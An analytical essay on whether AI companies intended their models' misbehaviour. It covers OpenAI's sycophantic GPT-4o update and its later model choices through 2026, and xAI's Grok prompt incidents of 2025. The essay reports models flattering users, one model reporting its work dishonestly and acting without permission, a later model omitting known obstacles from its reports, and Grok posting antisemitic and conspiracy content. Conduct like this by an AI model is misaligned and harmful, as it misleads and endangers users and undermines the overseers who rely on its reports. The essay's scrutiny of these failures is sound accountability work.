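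When the update launched, the current version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was two weeks old. Under the heading "Don't be sycophantic", it tells the model that it exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and OpenAI counts a pleasant, encouraging reply as a violation because it doesn't mention the error. By that standard, the praise for "shit on a stick" was a clear violation.

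Users had also complained about the previous update, which OpenAI released on 27 March. On 18 April one of them called ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met", in a post that appears in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*. Four days later, before the new release, Crouse (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* that the March update had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had brought this new behaviour to the company's attention.

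According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the new model's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and now says this was "the wrong call".

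Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the update, and that the company tested on users only the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One candidate, which staff came to call HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Such return visits had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

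The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and also found problems. The team thought it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite these concerns.

The two accounts agree that testers had doubts and that good numbers outweighed them. They differ most on whether anyone had identified the problem. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy in the Slack channel but left the word out of their formal findings, or if testers described extravagant praise as a matter of tone. But OpenAI's version suggests a vague unease, while the employees describe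 a fairly exact diagnosis.

I would trust the employees' version somewhat more if a dated message from the channel supported it. Seven months later, people who gave a warning may remember it as clearer than it was. Still, three employees described the channel, and OpenAI denied only that testers had explicitly flagged the problem in one kind of test.

The accounts also differ in how they describe users' approval. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure, but never mentions daily return visits when it explains the decision. These visits matter because they are worth money to the company in a way that a thumbs-up is not. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. If the people who approved HH believed that, they could have seen the higher figure as proof of a better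 product, without suspecting that flattery had caused it.

The accounts of OpenAI's tests for sycophancy are compatible. Its launch process included none, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was already developing some and then had to speed up that work. Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI therefore seems to have thought sycophancy worth measuring, but not urgent enough to delay a launch until it could measure it.

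### Accident or accepted risk

There is a good case that the flattery was an accident. It broke a rule that OpenAI had just republished, and the company expected the update to be so subtle that it made little effort to explain it. The ratings it relied on were bad at detecting this fault. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave a more general reason why a company that wants an honest model may fail to get one. He told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that a company trying to train sycophancy out of a model may only teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious".

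Other evidence that the flattery was accidental is weaker than it looks. The outcry seems to have surprised OpenAI, but it would also have surprised a company that knew its model flattered people and expected them to enjoy it. According to One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, OpenAI insisted in public and in private that the change was a mistake and not an intentional attempt to manipulate users' feelings. Even if that is entirely true, OpenAI could have accepted a risk of flattery without wanting to manipulate anybody.

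The rival reading is that OpenAI knew the model might be sycophantic and released it because users liked it. Mowshowitz's criticisms support part of this. He argues that training on thumbs-up ratings is a known cause of sycophancy, that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy even though its own specification names it as a fault, and that the company ignored the experts who noticed something wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, similarly concludes that OpenAI went ahead "despite recognized issues". It also cites a Financial Times report that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier that month. Those cuts are less direct evidence, since the testers still had enough time to notice that something was wrong with the model.

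Most of this is evidence only of carelessness. To show that OpenAI accepted the flattery, one would need evidence that the people who approved the launch took the testers' doubts to be about flattery and thought the extra visits were worth it.

The decision-makers knew that the testers had doubts, because OpenAI describes weighing those doubts against the numbers. It isn't known whether they heard the model described as "slightly off" or "sycophantic". Georgetown Law's open questions include what the company knew about the risk before 25 April and who authorised the release. Internal messages could answer both, and some may become public through the wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI, which numbered five by November 2025.

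An operator can aim at a behaviour, foresee and accept it, foresee it but wrongly trust that it will not happen, or not foresee it at all. There is no good evidence that OpenAI aimed at flattery this extreme, which made its product look ridiculous and broke its own rule. Nor can OpenAI claim that the problem was unforeseeable, since it admits it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the launch. The third possibility fits best, because OpenAI knew of the danger but wrongly took good test results to mean that this model was all right. If so, the company can fairly call the behaviour unintended, though the company was careless. Proof that the decision-makers had read and understood the Slack channel would make it more likely that they foresaw the flattery and accepted it.

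The answer is less favourable to OpenAI for the milder flattery that users had complained about since March. Altman agreed on the day of the release that the model was too much of a yes-man, and two days later he blamed the last couple of updates, not just the newest. If he and his colleagues already thought so before 24 April, they were tolerating a known fault when they released HH. But Altman first admitted the problem publicly after the rollout had begun, so he may not have noticed it earlier.

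The speed of the rollback is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended, because the company had an earlier version ready to restore and a weekend of ridicule had given it reason to act quickly.

### What OpenAI promised

On 29 April, OpenAI promised to change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It said it would steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, add guardrails for honesty, and let more people test models before release. It also planned to offer several default personalities, and said it was exploring ways to give the public a say in ChatGPT's default behaviour.

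The promises of 2 May were mostly about how the company would approve and announce new models:

- OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block the launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
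- It would give more weight to the judgement of staff who try out a model by talking to it.
- In some cases, it would first offer a new model to users who volunteered to test it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it had been slow to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that such use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

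The promise to block launches is the most relevant to HH, because the testers' doubts might then have been enough to stop its launch. It is also the hardest to keep, since the company would have to hold back models that users like. Mowshowitz was stunned that behaviour problems previously could not block a launch. He wanted to go further and give the expert testers a veto, so that anyone who wanted to launch despite their objections would have to persuade them first.

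OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. Lowe thought including them at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, predicted that the company's way of training on user feedback would "inevitably lead to further issues like this one". By its own account, OpenAI now knew that these ratings could favour agreeable answers. If it kept using them as a reward and a later model flattered users for the same reason, its claim that the result was an accident would be much weaker.

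## What OpenAI kept, restored and later cut after the withdrawal

The model that OpenAI restored on 28 April 2025 also flattered people. The version it withdrew, HH, had replaced a late-March update that staff called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG. OpenAI's own account also suggests this, since it wrote in its post-mortem that it restored "the previous GPT‑4o version", and its last update before HH was the one of 27 March. Some reports have named an older version.

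Altman's complaint on 27 April about "the last couple of" updates covered both GG and HH, yet OpenAI began restoring GG the next day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI would have lost by reverting to an earlier version. OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". That was probably true compared with HH, but users could not have learned from it that Altman had criticised both updates.

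OpenAI rejected the amount of flattery in April rather than flattery as such, since GG, the model it restored, also flattered users, though more mildly. It can truthfully say that it never intended a model that praised "shit on a stick", but it cannot say the same of GG's flattery after 27 April. By then it knew about the problem and chose to put GG back, so it tolerated that flattery from then on, whatever had first caused it.

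The choice is defensible because OpenAI needed a working model on the Monday, and the previous one was the obvious candidate. Going back further might not have helped much, since Joanne Jang had called ChatGPT "maybe overly friendly" as early as October 2024. Removing the remaining flattery probably meant retraining, and OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o had come roughly ten weeks apart. GPT-4o stayed the default for just over three more months, which is not long by that standard.

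ChatGPT may have done a lot of harm in those months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer, and found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One of the three, a Californian teenager, died earlier in April, before the rollback. OpenAI did not see how common such conversations were, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress. It knew that its model flattered people but not how badly this affected some of them, so its tolerance of the flattery does not show that it accepted the harm. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, takes a harsher view of training chatbots to keep people coming back, and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that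 some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and the charity Common Sense Media compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The change to GPT-5 therefore reduced flattery in OpenAI's default model considerably more than the rollback had.

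OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from the app. Many users objected, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Altman told Platformer that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". OpenAI had assumed almost everyone would welcome an upgrade and had not considered how attached some people were to particular models.

This second reversal weakens the case for treating the speed of the first as proof of what OpenAI wanted. In April the company withdrew a flattering model within days of complaints, and in August it restored one just as quickly. By the reasoning that takes the April withdrawal as a sign that OpenAI disliked flattery, the August restoration should mean that it disliked removing it. A simpler explanation for both is that OpenAI responds quickly when many users are angry and it has an earlier model ready. The content of the August response is more informative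 than its speed. OpenAI kept the less flattering model as the default and offered the old one only to people who paid, so it stood by its decision for most users but started selling access to a manner it had just tried to move away from.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues later measured the reaction by studying 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, an app that offers artificial companions. Boles (2026) describes the study in *Chatbot attachment issues*. The team compared posts from the 30 days before and after a major change to each product. The changes were the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT and Replika's sudden removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The researchers classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and noted whether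 the writer expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

The share of negative posts rose from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT and from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 15 per cent of the ChatGPT posts that expressed such loss also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that these words are not clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most.

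The 13-point rise for ChatGPT also does not measure how much people missed the flattery, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in other ways. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists complaints that GPT-5 was colder, overcautious and worse at simple tasks. People can miss a model for reasons unrelated to its warmth. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some of the users quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) praised its writing, and one called it the only usable model for cybersecurity research.

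The episode taught OpenAI that it would lose goodwill by making ChatGPT less agreeable. Altman told Platformer that only "a very small percentage" of users had intense relationships with a model. OpenAI's safety team later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

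### Code Orange

OpenAI was working on both safety and popularity that autumn, and the two goals sometimes conflicted. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and that this work reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers could choose personalities including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

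Also in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and warned that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A November update then returned the model to a warmer tone, a change that The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* attributes to users who missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

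Any business wants customers to return, and OpenAI could meet a target for daily users without flattering them, through faster answers, better search or new features. But OpenAI had learned from HH that a flattering model could bring people back more often, and Turley wrote that a lack of connection had caused the shortfall. OpenAI had also run a month-long study of 981 people with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may simply use it more. Staff who had to meet the target therefore knew that flattery could help and had reason to think it risky.

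A memo that Altman sent to employees in December is more direct evidence. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Magzter as *Sam Altmans Sprint to Correct OpenAIs Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that he told them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals included one-click user feedback, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the article, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it, because it had greatly increased the number of daily users.

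The memo broke no commitment, since OpenAI had never promised to give up such feedback, but it does change how the company could explain a later failure. In April 2025 OpenAI could plausibly claim that it had not understood how user ratings would combine with its other changes. By December its chief executive knew the danger and wanted to use the ratings more, trusting that the company's precautions would work. Unless that trust has a basis, such as new models passing tests for sycophancy, it would be hard to tell from indifference.

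OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it. The removal is weak evidence that OpenAI had rejected the model's manner for good. TechRadar quotes the company's later statement that it will "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back", which frees computing power for newer ones. OpenAI would probably have retired GPT-4o at about that time even if the model had not flattered users.

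### Flattery across the industry

Other companies' models flattered people too. In March 2026, Stanford researchers published a study in *Science* of 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. Tom's Guide reports that when given personal dilemmas, the models took the user's side 49 per cent more often than humans did. This figure is relative, so if people sided with the user in 40 dilemmas out of 100, the models would do so in about 60.

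A gap this large would be hard to explain by saying that users were usually right, although agreement is not always flattery and the human judges may sometimes have been too harsh. The figure covers 11 models together, so it does not show which company's models were worst, and it does not include the models that OpenAI released later in 2026.

The study's 2,400 or so participants also preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. Users in OpenAI's trial of HH a year earlier had similarly liked the version that the company's own specialists thought was off. An operator that trains on people's approval will tend to get flattery even if it doesn't intend to, and this could happen at several companies at once. A deliberate plan at OpenAI is therefore less necessary to explain the flattery. Operators also had less excuse to claim ignorance after March 2026,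 because researchers had shown in a leading journal that the problem was common and that users' preferences would not correct it.

### What OpenAI gave up for shorter, less flattering answers

OpenAI kept trying to make ChatGPT plainer during 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 Instant partly to feel less "cringe" and GPT-5.5 Instant, two months later, to give more concise answers. But GPT-6 Luna, which began reaching free users on 8 October according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), was much wordier than its predecessor. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) that the average answer on one test of medical questions grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289.

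Three weeks later, on 29 October, OpenAI updated Luna to give shorter answers with less flattering language. The change applied to people who use ChatGPT for free, without an account, or on the lower-priced Go plan. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans would get the new version only after reaching their message limit for the main model.

The same day, OpenAI published safety results for the new version. Infobae (2026) reports that this version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of the company's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. It also scored lower on HealthBench and MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's tests of answers about health and mental health.

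| Test | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | −3.05 |

The fall on the mental health test is probably not due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old score was equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is 0.97 × √2, or about 1.4 points. The fall is about 2.2 times that. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, roughly one time in 40. The result is particularly awkward because people in distress were among those flattery had harmed most.

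OpenAI measured these losses and released the model anyway, so it could not fairly call the extra errors unintended. They resemble the loss that Anthropic accepted when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning. Accepting a loss is stronger evidence than an apology that a company did not want flattery, because apologizing is easy and a company that secretly valued flattery would have little reason to give up accuracy to reduce it.

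But it isn't clear that OpenAI made the sacrifice to reduce flattery. The average answer on the health test shrank by 12 per cent, from 3,361 characters to 2,970, and shorter answers generally cost less to produce. The update mainly reached the users who bring in the least money, so saving on computing could have been part of the motive. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, had also sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of concealing features that made ChatGPT extremely agreeable in order to keep people, including children, on the service. The lawsuit may have sped up the update, but OpenAI had been working on conciseness since at least the spring.

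OpenAI also did not show how much flattery it had removed. Infobae cites the technology site Mixed, which noted that the announcement included no sample conversations or comparative results for tone. Outsiders know roughly how much accuracy the company gave up, but have only its own description of the reduction in flattery.

Cutting flattery may not have caused the errors. OpenAI changed the length and the tone together, and deleting "Excellent question!" from the start of an answer removes no medical information. The shorter length is a more likely cause of the lower health scores, since a brief answer may leave out a warning or fail to ask about a symptom. It is a less obvious cause of the factual errors, because a shorter answer usually makes fewer claims that could be wrong. This suggests that the retraining also affected how reliably the model handled facts. To separate these effects,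 OpenAI would have to train one version only to be brief and another only to flatter less, then test both against the version of 7 October.

An earlier update suggests that a model can become less agreeable without becoming less accurate. According to *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol, then the main model for paying users, in August 2026 to give more focused answers and to correct people when merely agreeing would not help them. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68 per cent less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The new model was also better at using the sources it found, which could have hidden a small loss of accuracy caused by the change in manner. Still, if a model can become both less flattering and more accurate, the losses in October look more like a fault in one round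 of training than an unavoidable result of making the model more honest.

OpenAI's written position changed less than its models did. In the revised Model Spec, published on the day of the Arizona lawsuit, the company warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the revision similar to the old version in philosophy and practice. But OpenAI also wants the model's tone to adapt to each person's preferences, and some people prefer to hear that they are right. So even if the company opposes flattery in principle, it still has to decide how much warmth is too much for each model.

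### A test of the promise to block launches

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, for the kind of reason that its 2025 post-mortem had said would block a launch. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

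The model had improved in another way by becoming less lazy. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and getting it to persist through difficulties. According to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, Jain confirmed that the model had fallen short in keeping to its permissions and reporting its work to users.

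Shelving the model is real evidence that OpenAI changed its procedures. OpenAI had listed deception among the faults that could stop a launch, and cancelling a leading model weeks before its release is expensive. But the decision was easier than the one about HH. A model that takes unauthorised actions can damage customers' files and accounts, and by September 2026 several companies' models had alarmed the public by breaking into outside systems during tests. HH posed no such obvious danger, and a few specialists objected to it because they disliked its manner. OpenAI would face a test more like HH if its staff again thought that a popular model was too flattering.

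The launch of GPT-6 Luna came closer to that. OpenAI's safety report for the model included a test of whether it encouraged users under 18 to depend on it emotionally. According to 华尔街见闻, the score fell from 0.927 for the previous model to 0.734 (higher is better). OpenAI released Luna anyway, about a week and a half after the news that it had shelved Astra. Emotional reliance is not the same as flattery, but the company had named it in the 2025 post-mortem as a concern that its launch process did not yet cover. By November, OpenAI was advertising better protection for teenagers against emotional reliance in GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for paying subscribers.

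OpenAI also seems to have accepted a milder form of one of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles the incomplete reporting that had helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, though the new fault may have been much less serious. Unless OpenAI states in advance how serious a fault must be to stop a launch, outsiders cannot tell whether a model met the standard or the company relaxed it.

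## Grok's prompt changes, February to July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Its problems came largely from its system prompt, whereas the flattery in OpenAI's model came from training. Three times between February and July 2025, xAI quickly withdrew instructions that had led Grok to give answers the company disowned. It blamed an employee in February, an unauthorised change in May and old code in July.

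Users of X, the social network that xAI owns, can tag @grok in a post and the bot will reply in public. Grok is also a private chat assistant with its own website and apps. The two versions have separate system prompts, so xAI can remove a line from one and keep it in the other. Because of this, reporters later reached contradictory conclusions about what the company had changed.

### February: an instruction to protect Musk and Trump

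xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February. Within days, users were sharing answers in which the new model said that Musk and President Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder and its head of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it.

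*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that when users then asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, the reasoning displayed with its answer mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out. He also said that Musk had not been involved, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

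The instruction did what its author wanted, so "unintended" describes it poorly. xAI's defence was that the author had no authority to add it. That is a valid defence if an operator intends only what its authorised decision-makers intend, and the quick removal is consistent with it. But by Babuschkin's own account, one person could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without anyone else's approval. He still said "the system is working as it should", because users could see the prompt and had caught the line after it went live.

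Removing the line may not have restored the earlier answers. When Nolan asked Grok the question, it replied that Musk did amplify disinformation but was "not the top dog in some grand disinformation scheme". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI had adjusted the model in some other way, but this is only a suspicion, since chatbots' answers also vary by chance. When somebody called for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

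### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about other things. The phrase refers to a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk had repeatedly promoted. Users who asked about a baseball player's pay, a photograph of a dog or the cartoon character SpongeBob received paragraphs about attacks on white farmers. When they objected, Grok sometimes apologised and then went straight back to the subject.

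Several of Grok's replies stated that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real. Chatbots' explanations of their own behaviour can be false, but xAI soon confirmed part of this one. It said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt early that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also said the change violated its policies and core values. xAI restored the old prompt and published its explanation within about two days.

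As in February, whoever wrote the instruction must have wanted Grok to give a political message like this, but surely not to people asking about baseball. An instruction meant for one topic had apparently affected all of them, so the constant repetition was probably an accident.

On 15 May, Grok told a user it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, a figure it attributed to "mainstream sources". The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt had also made Grok question mainstream accounts in general, and that this unintentionally extended to the Holocaust. xAI did not say whether the prompt change was to blame. Either way, the company now had an example of how badly Grok could go wrong when it questioned established facts.

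xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could check them. It would introduce stricter reviews, so that no employee could change the prompt alone. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication was a real concession. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) notes that xAI and Anthropic were among the only major AI companies to make their prompts public.

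However, xAI's promise of reviews suggests that the weakness Babuschkin had described in February was still there in May. If so, xAI could no longer say, as it could after the first incident, that it had not realised an employee might do this. It had either not thought the risk worth fixing or not got round to fixing it. If the company's account is true, it did not intend either behaviour, but it tolerated the weakness that made both possible.

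### July: from Musk's complaint to Grok's praise of Hitler

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this was true. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek found several falsehoods among the suggestions, including claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

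On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. On 6 July, at 7:01 PM Eastern time, xAI added new lines to the published prompt. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025), an article in The Verge, the company instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated.

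These lines did what Musk had said he wanted. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education charity CivAI, said the new prompt was more aggressive than its predecessor. The article was published just before the scandal became widely known, and the complaints in it are about ordinary partisanship. Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

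At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that feeds instructions to the Grok bot on X. On Tuesday its posts became much worse. An account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a catchphrase antisemites use about Jewish names. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok chose Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game villain. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape scenes.

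xAI says its staff noticed the posts on Tuesday morning. During the day it removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, and at 3:13 PM Pacific time it switched the bot off on X, just over 16 hours after the update. It also deleted many of the posts. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. A fuller explanation followed late on Friday, in which xAI apologised for "horrific behavior", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

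Sixteen hours is quick for finding an unknown fault, but xAI could have switched off the bot before finding it. If staff noticed the posts before noon, they left the bot running for at least three more hours, which is rather slow for a company that had promised constant monitoring seven weeks earlier. That delay would be only weak evidence that xAI was content with the posts, since companies often hope to repair a product without taking it offline, but it wouldn't support the idea that xAI reacted as soon as it knew.

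### How xAI says it found the cause

The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's technical statement in full. The company says its update accidentally reactivated "deprecated" code, which is code that programmers have marked as obsolete but not yet deleted. This code added eleven old instructions to the bot's prompt. Most were harmless, such as one to reply in the same language as the post.

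To find the harmful ones, xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation is a test in which engineers remove one part of a system to see what changes. With a prompt, they might proceed as follows:

1. They take posts that led to hateful replies and run them through the bot again with all the instructions in place, to check that the hateful replies return.
2. They remove one instruction and generate a fresh set of replies to the same posts. They need many replies, because a chatbot can answer the same post in different ways.
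3. They put that instruction back, remove the next one, and repeat.
4. They compare the results. If hateful replies become much rarer without a particular line, that line was helping to cause them.

xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". By xAI's account, these led Grok to put engaging replies above its core values and to reinforce whatever hatred was already in a thread.

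This method is much better than guessing, but it can miss a cause when two instructions produce a behaviour together. Suppose hateful replies appear only when a prompt contains both a permission to be politically incorrect and an instruction to match the user's tone. Removing either line would stop them. Engineers who tested only the tone instruction would correctly find that it had caused the replies, but could wrongly conclude that the permission had nothing to do with them.

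xAI may have made this mistake. Its statement covers the eleven old instructions and never mentions the public line that it had added on Sunday and removed on Tuesday. Perhaps the company tested that line too and found it innocent, but it published no figures from any of its tests, so outsiders cannot check.

### How well the explanation holds up

The timing supports xAI's account. The public "politically incorrect" line had been in the prompt for about 31 hours when the update of 7 July went live, and the praise of Hitler that reporters quote came after the update. If the public line had been enough to cause such posts, they would probably have appeared sooner. The old instructions also explain why neo-Nazis could so easily draw these posts from the bot, since it was supposed to reflect their tone.

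Musk's and xAI's explanations do less to account for the Nazi references that, Engadget notes, Grok sometimes produced without any prompting. Musk's remark about compliance cannot explain these, because there was no request to comply with. xAI's explanation does somewhat better, since a bot that favours engaging replies and does not avoid offence might post something outrageous unprompted. But such a bot could have been outrageous about any subject, and it is still unclear why its posts were so often antisemitic.

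Some of the trouble also began before the update. Over the weekend, before xAI had added even the public line, Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominated the major Hollywood studios and that critics blamed them for progressive themes in films. Daily Dot mentions strange posts going back to 5 July. Neither the old code nor the public line can have caused these early posts. They more likely came from the improvement Musk announced on 4 July, about which xAI said little, or from some older tendency in the model. The Hollywood answer was far milder than what followed, so the update may still have made a smaller problem much worse.

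xAI stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is true in the sense that the company had not changed the model that night. However, a model's training determines how far a few lines of text can push it. Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it very credulous to blame the prompt, because other companies' models do not turn to Nazism after a small edit. Bicking argued that even if the edit did set Grok off, this would show that xAI took a looser approach to safety than its competitors. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly told NPR that models learn from unfiltered text from the internet and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the worst of it.

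Bicking may have exaggerated how well other models resist, and nobody seems to have run the same eleven instructions on ChatGPT or Claude. But his conclusion fits the evidence from May, when Grok questioned the Holocaust. That gave xAI good reason, two months later, to test whether a bolder prompt would produce more such statements. xAI says it tests each prompt against the range of people who use X before release. If it did so here, the tests missed a problem that trolls found within hours.

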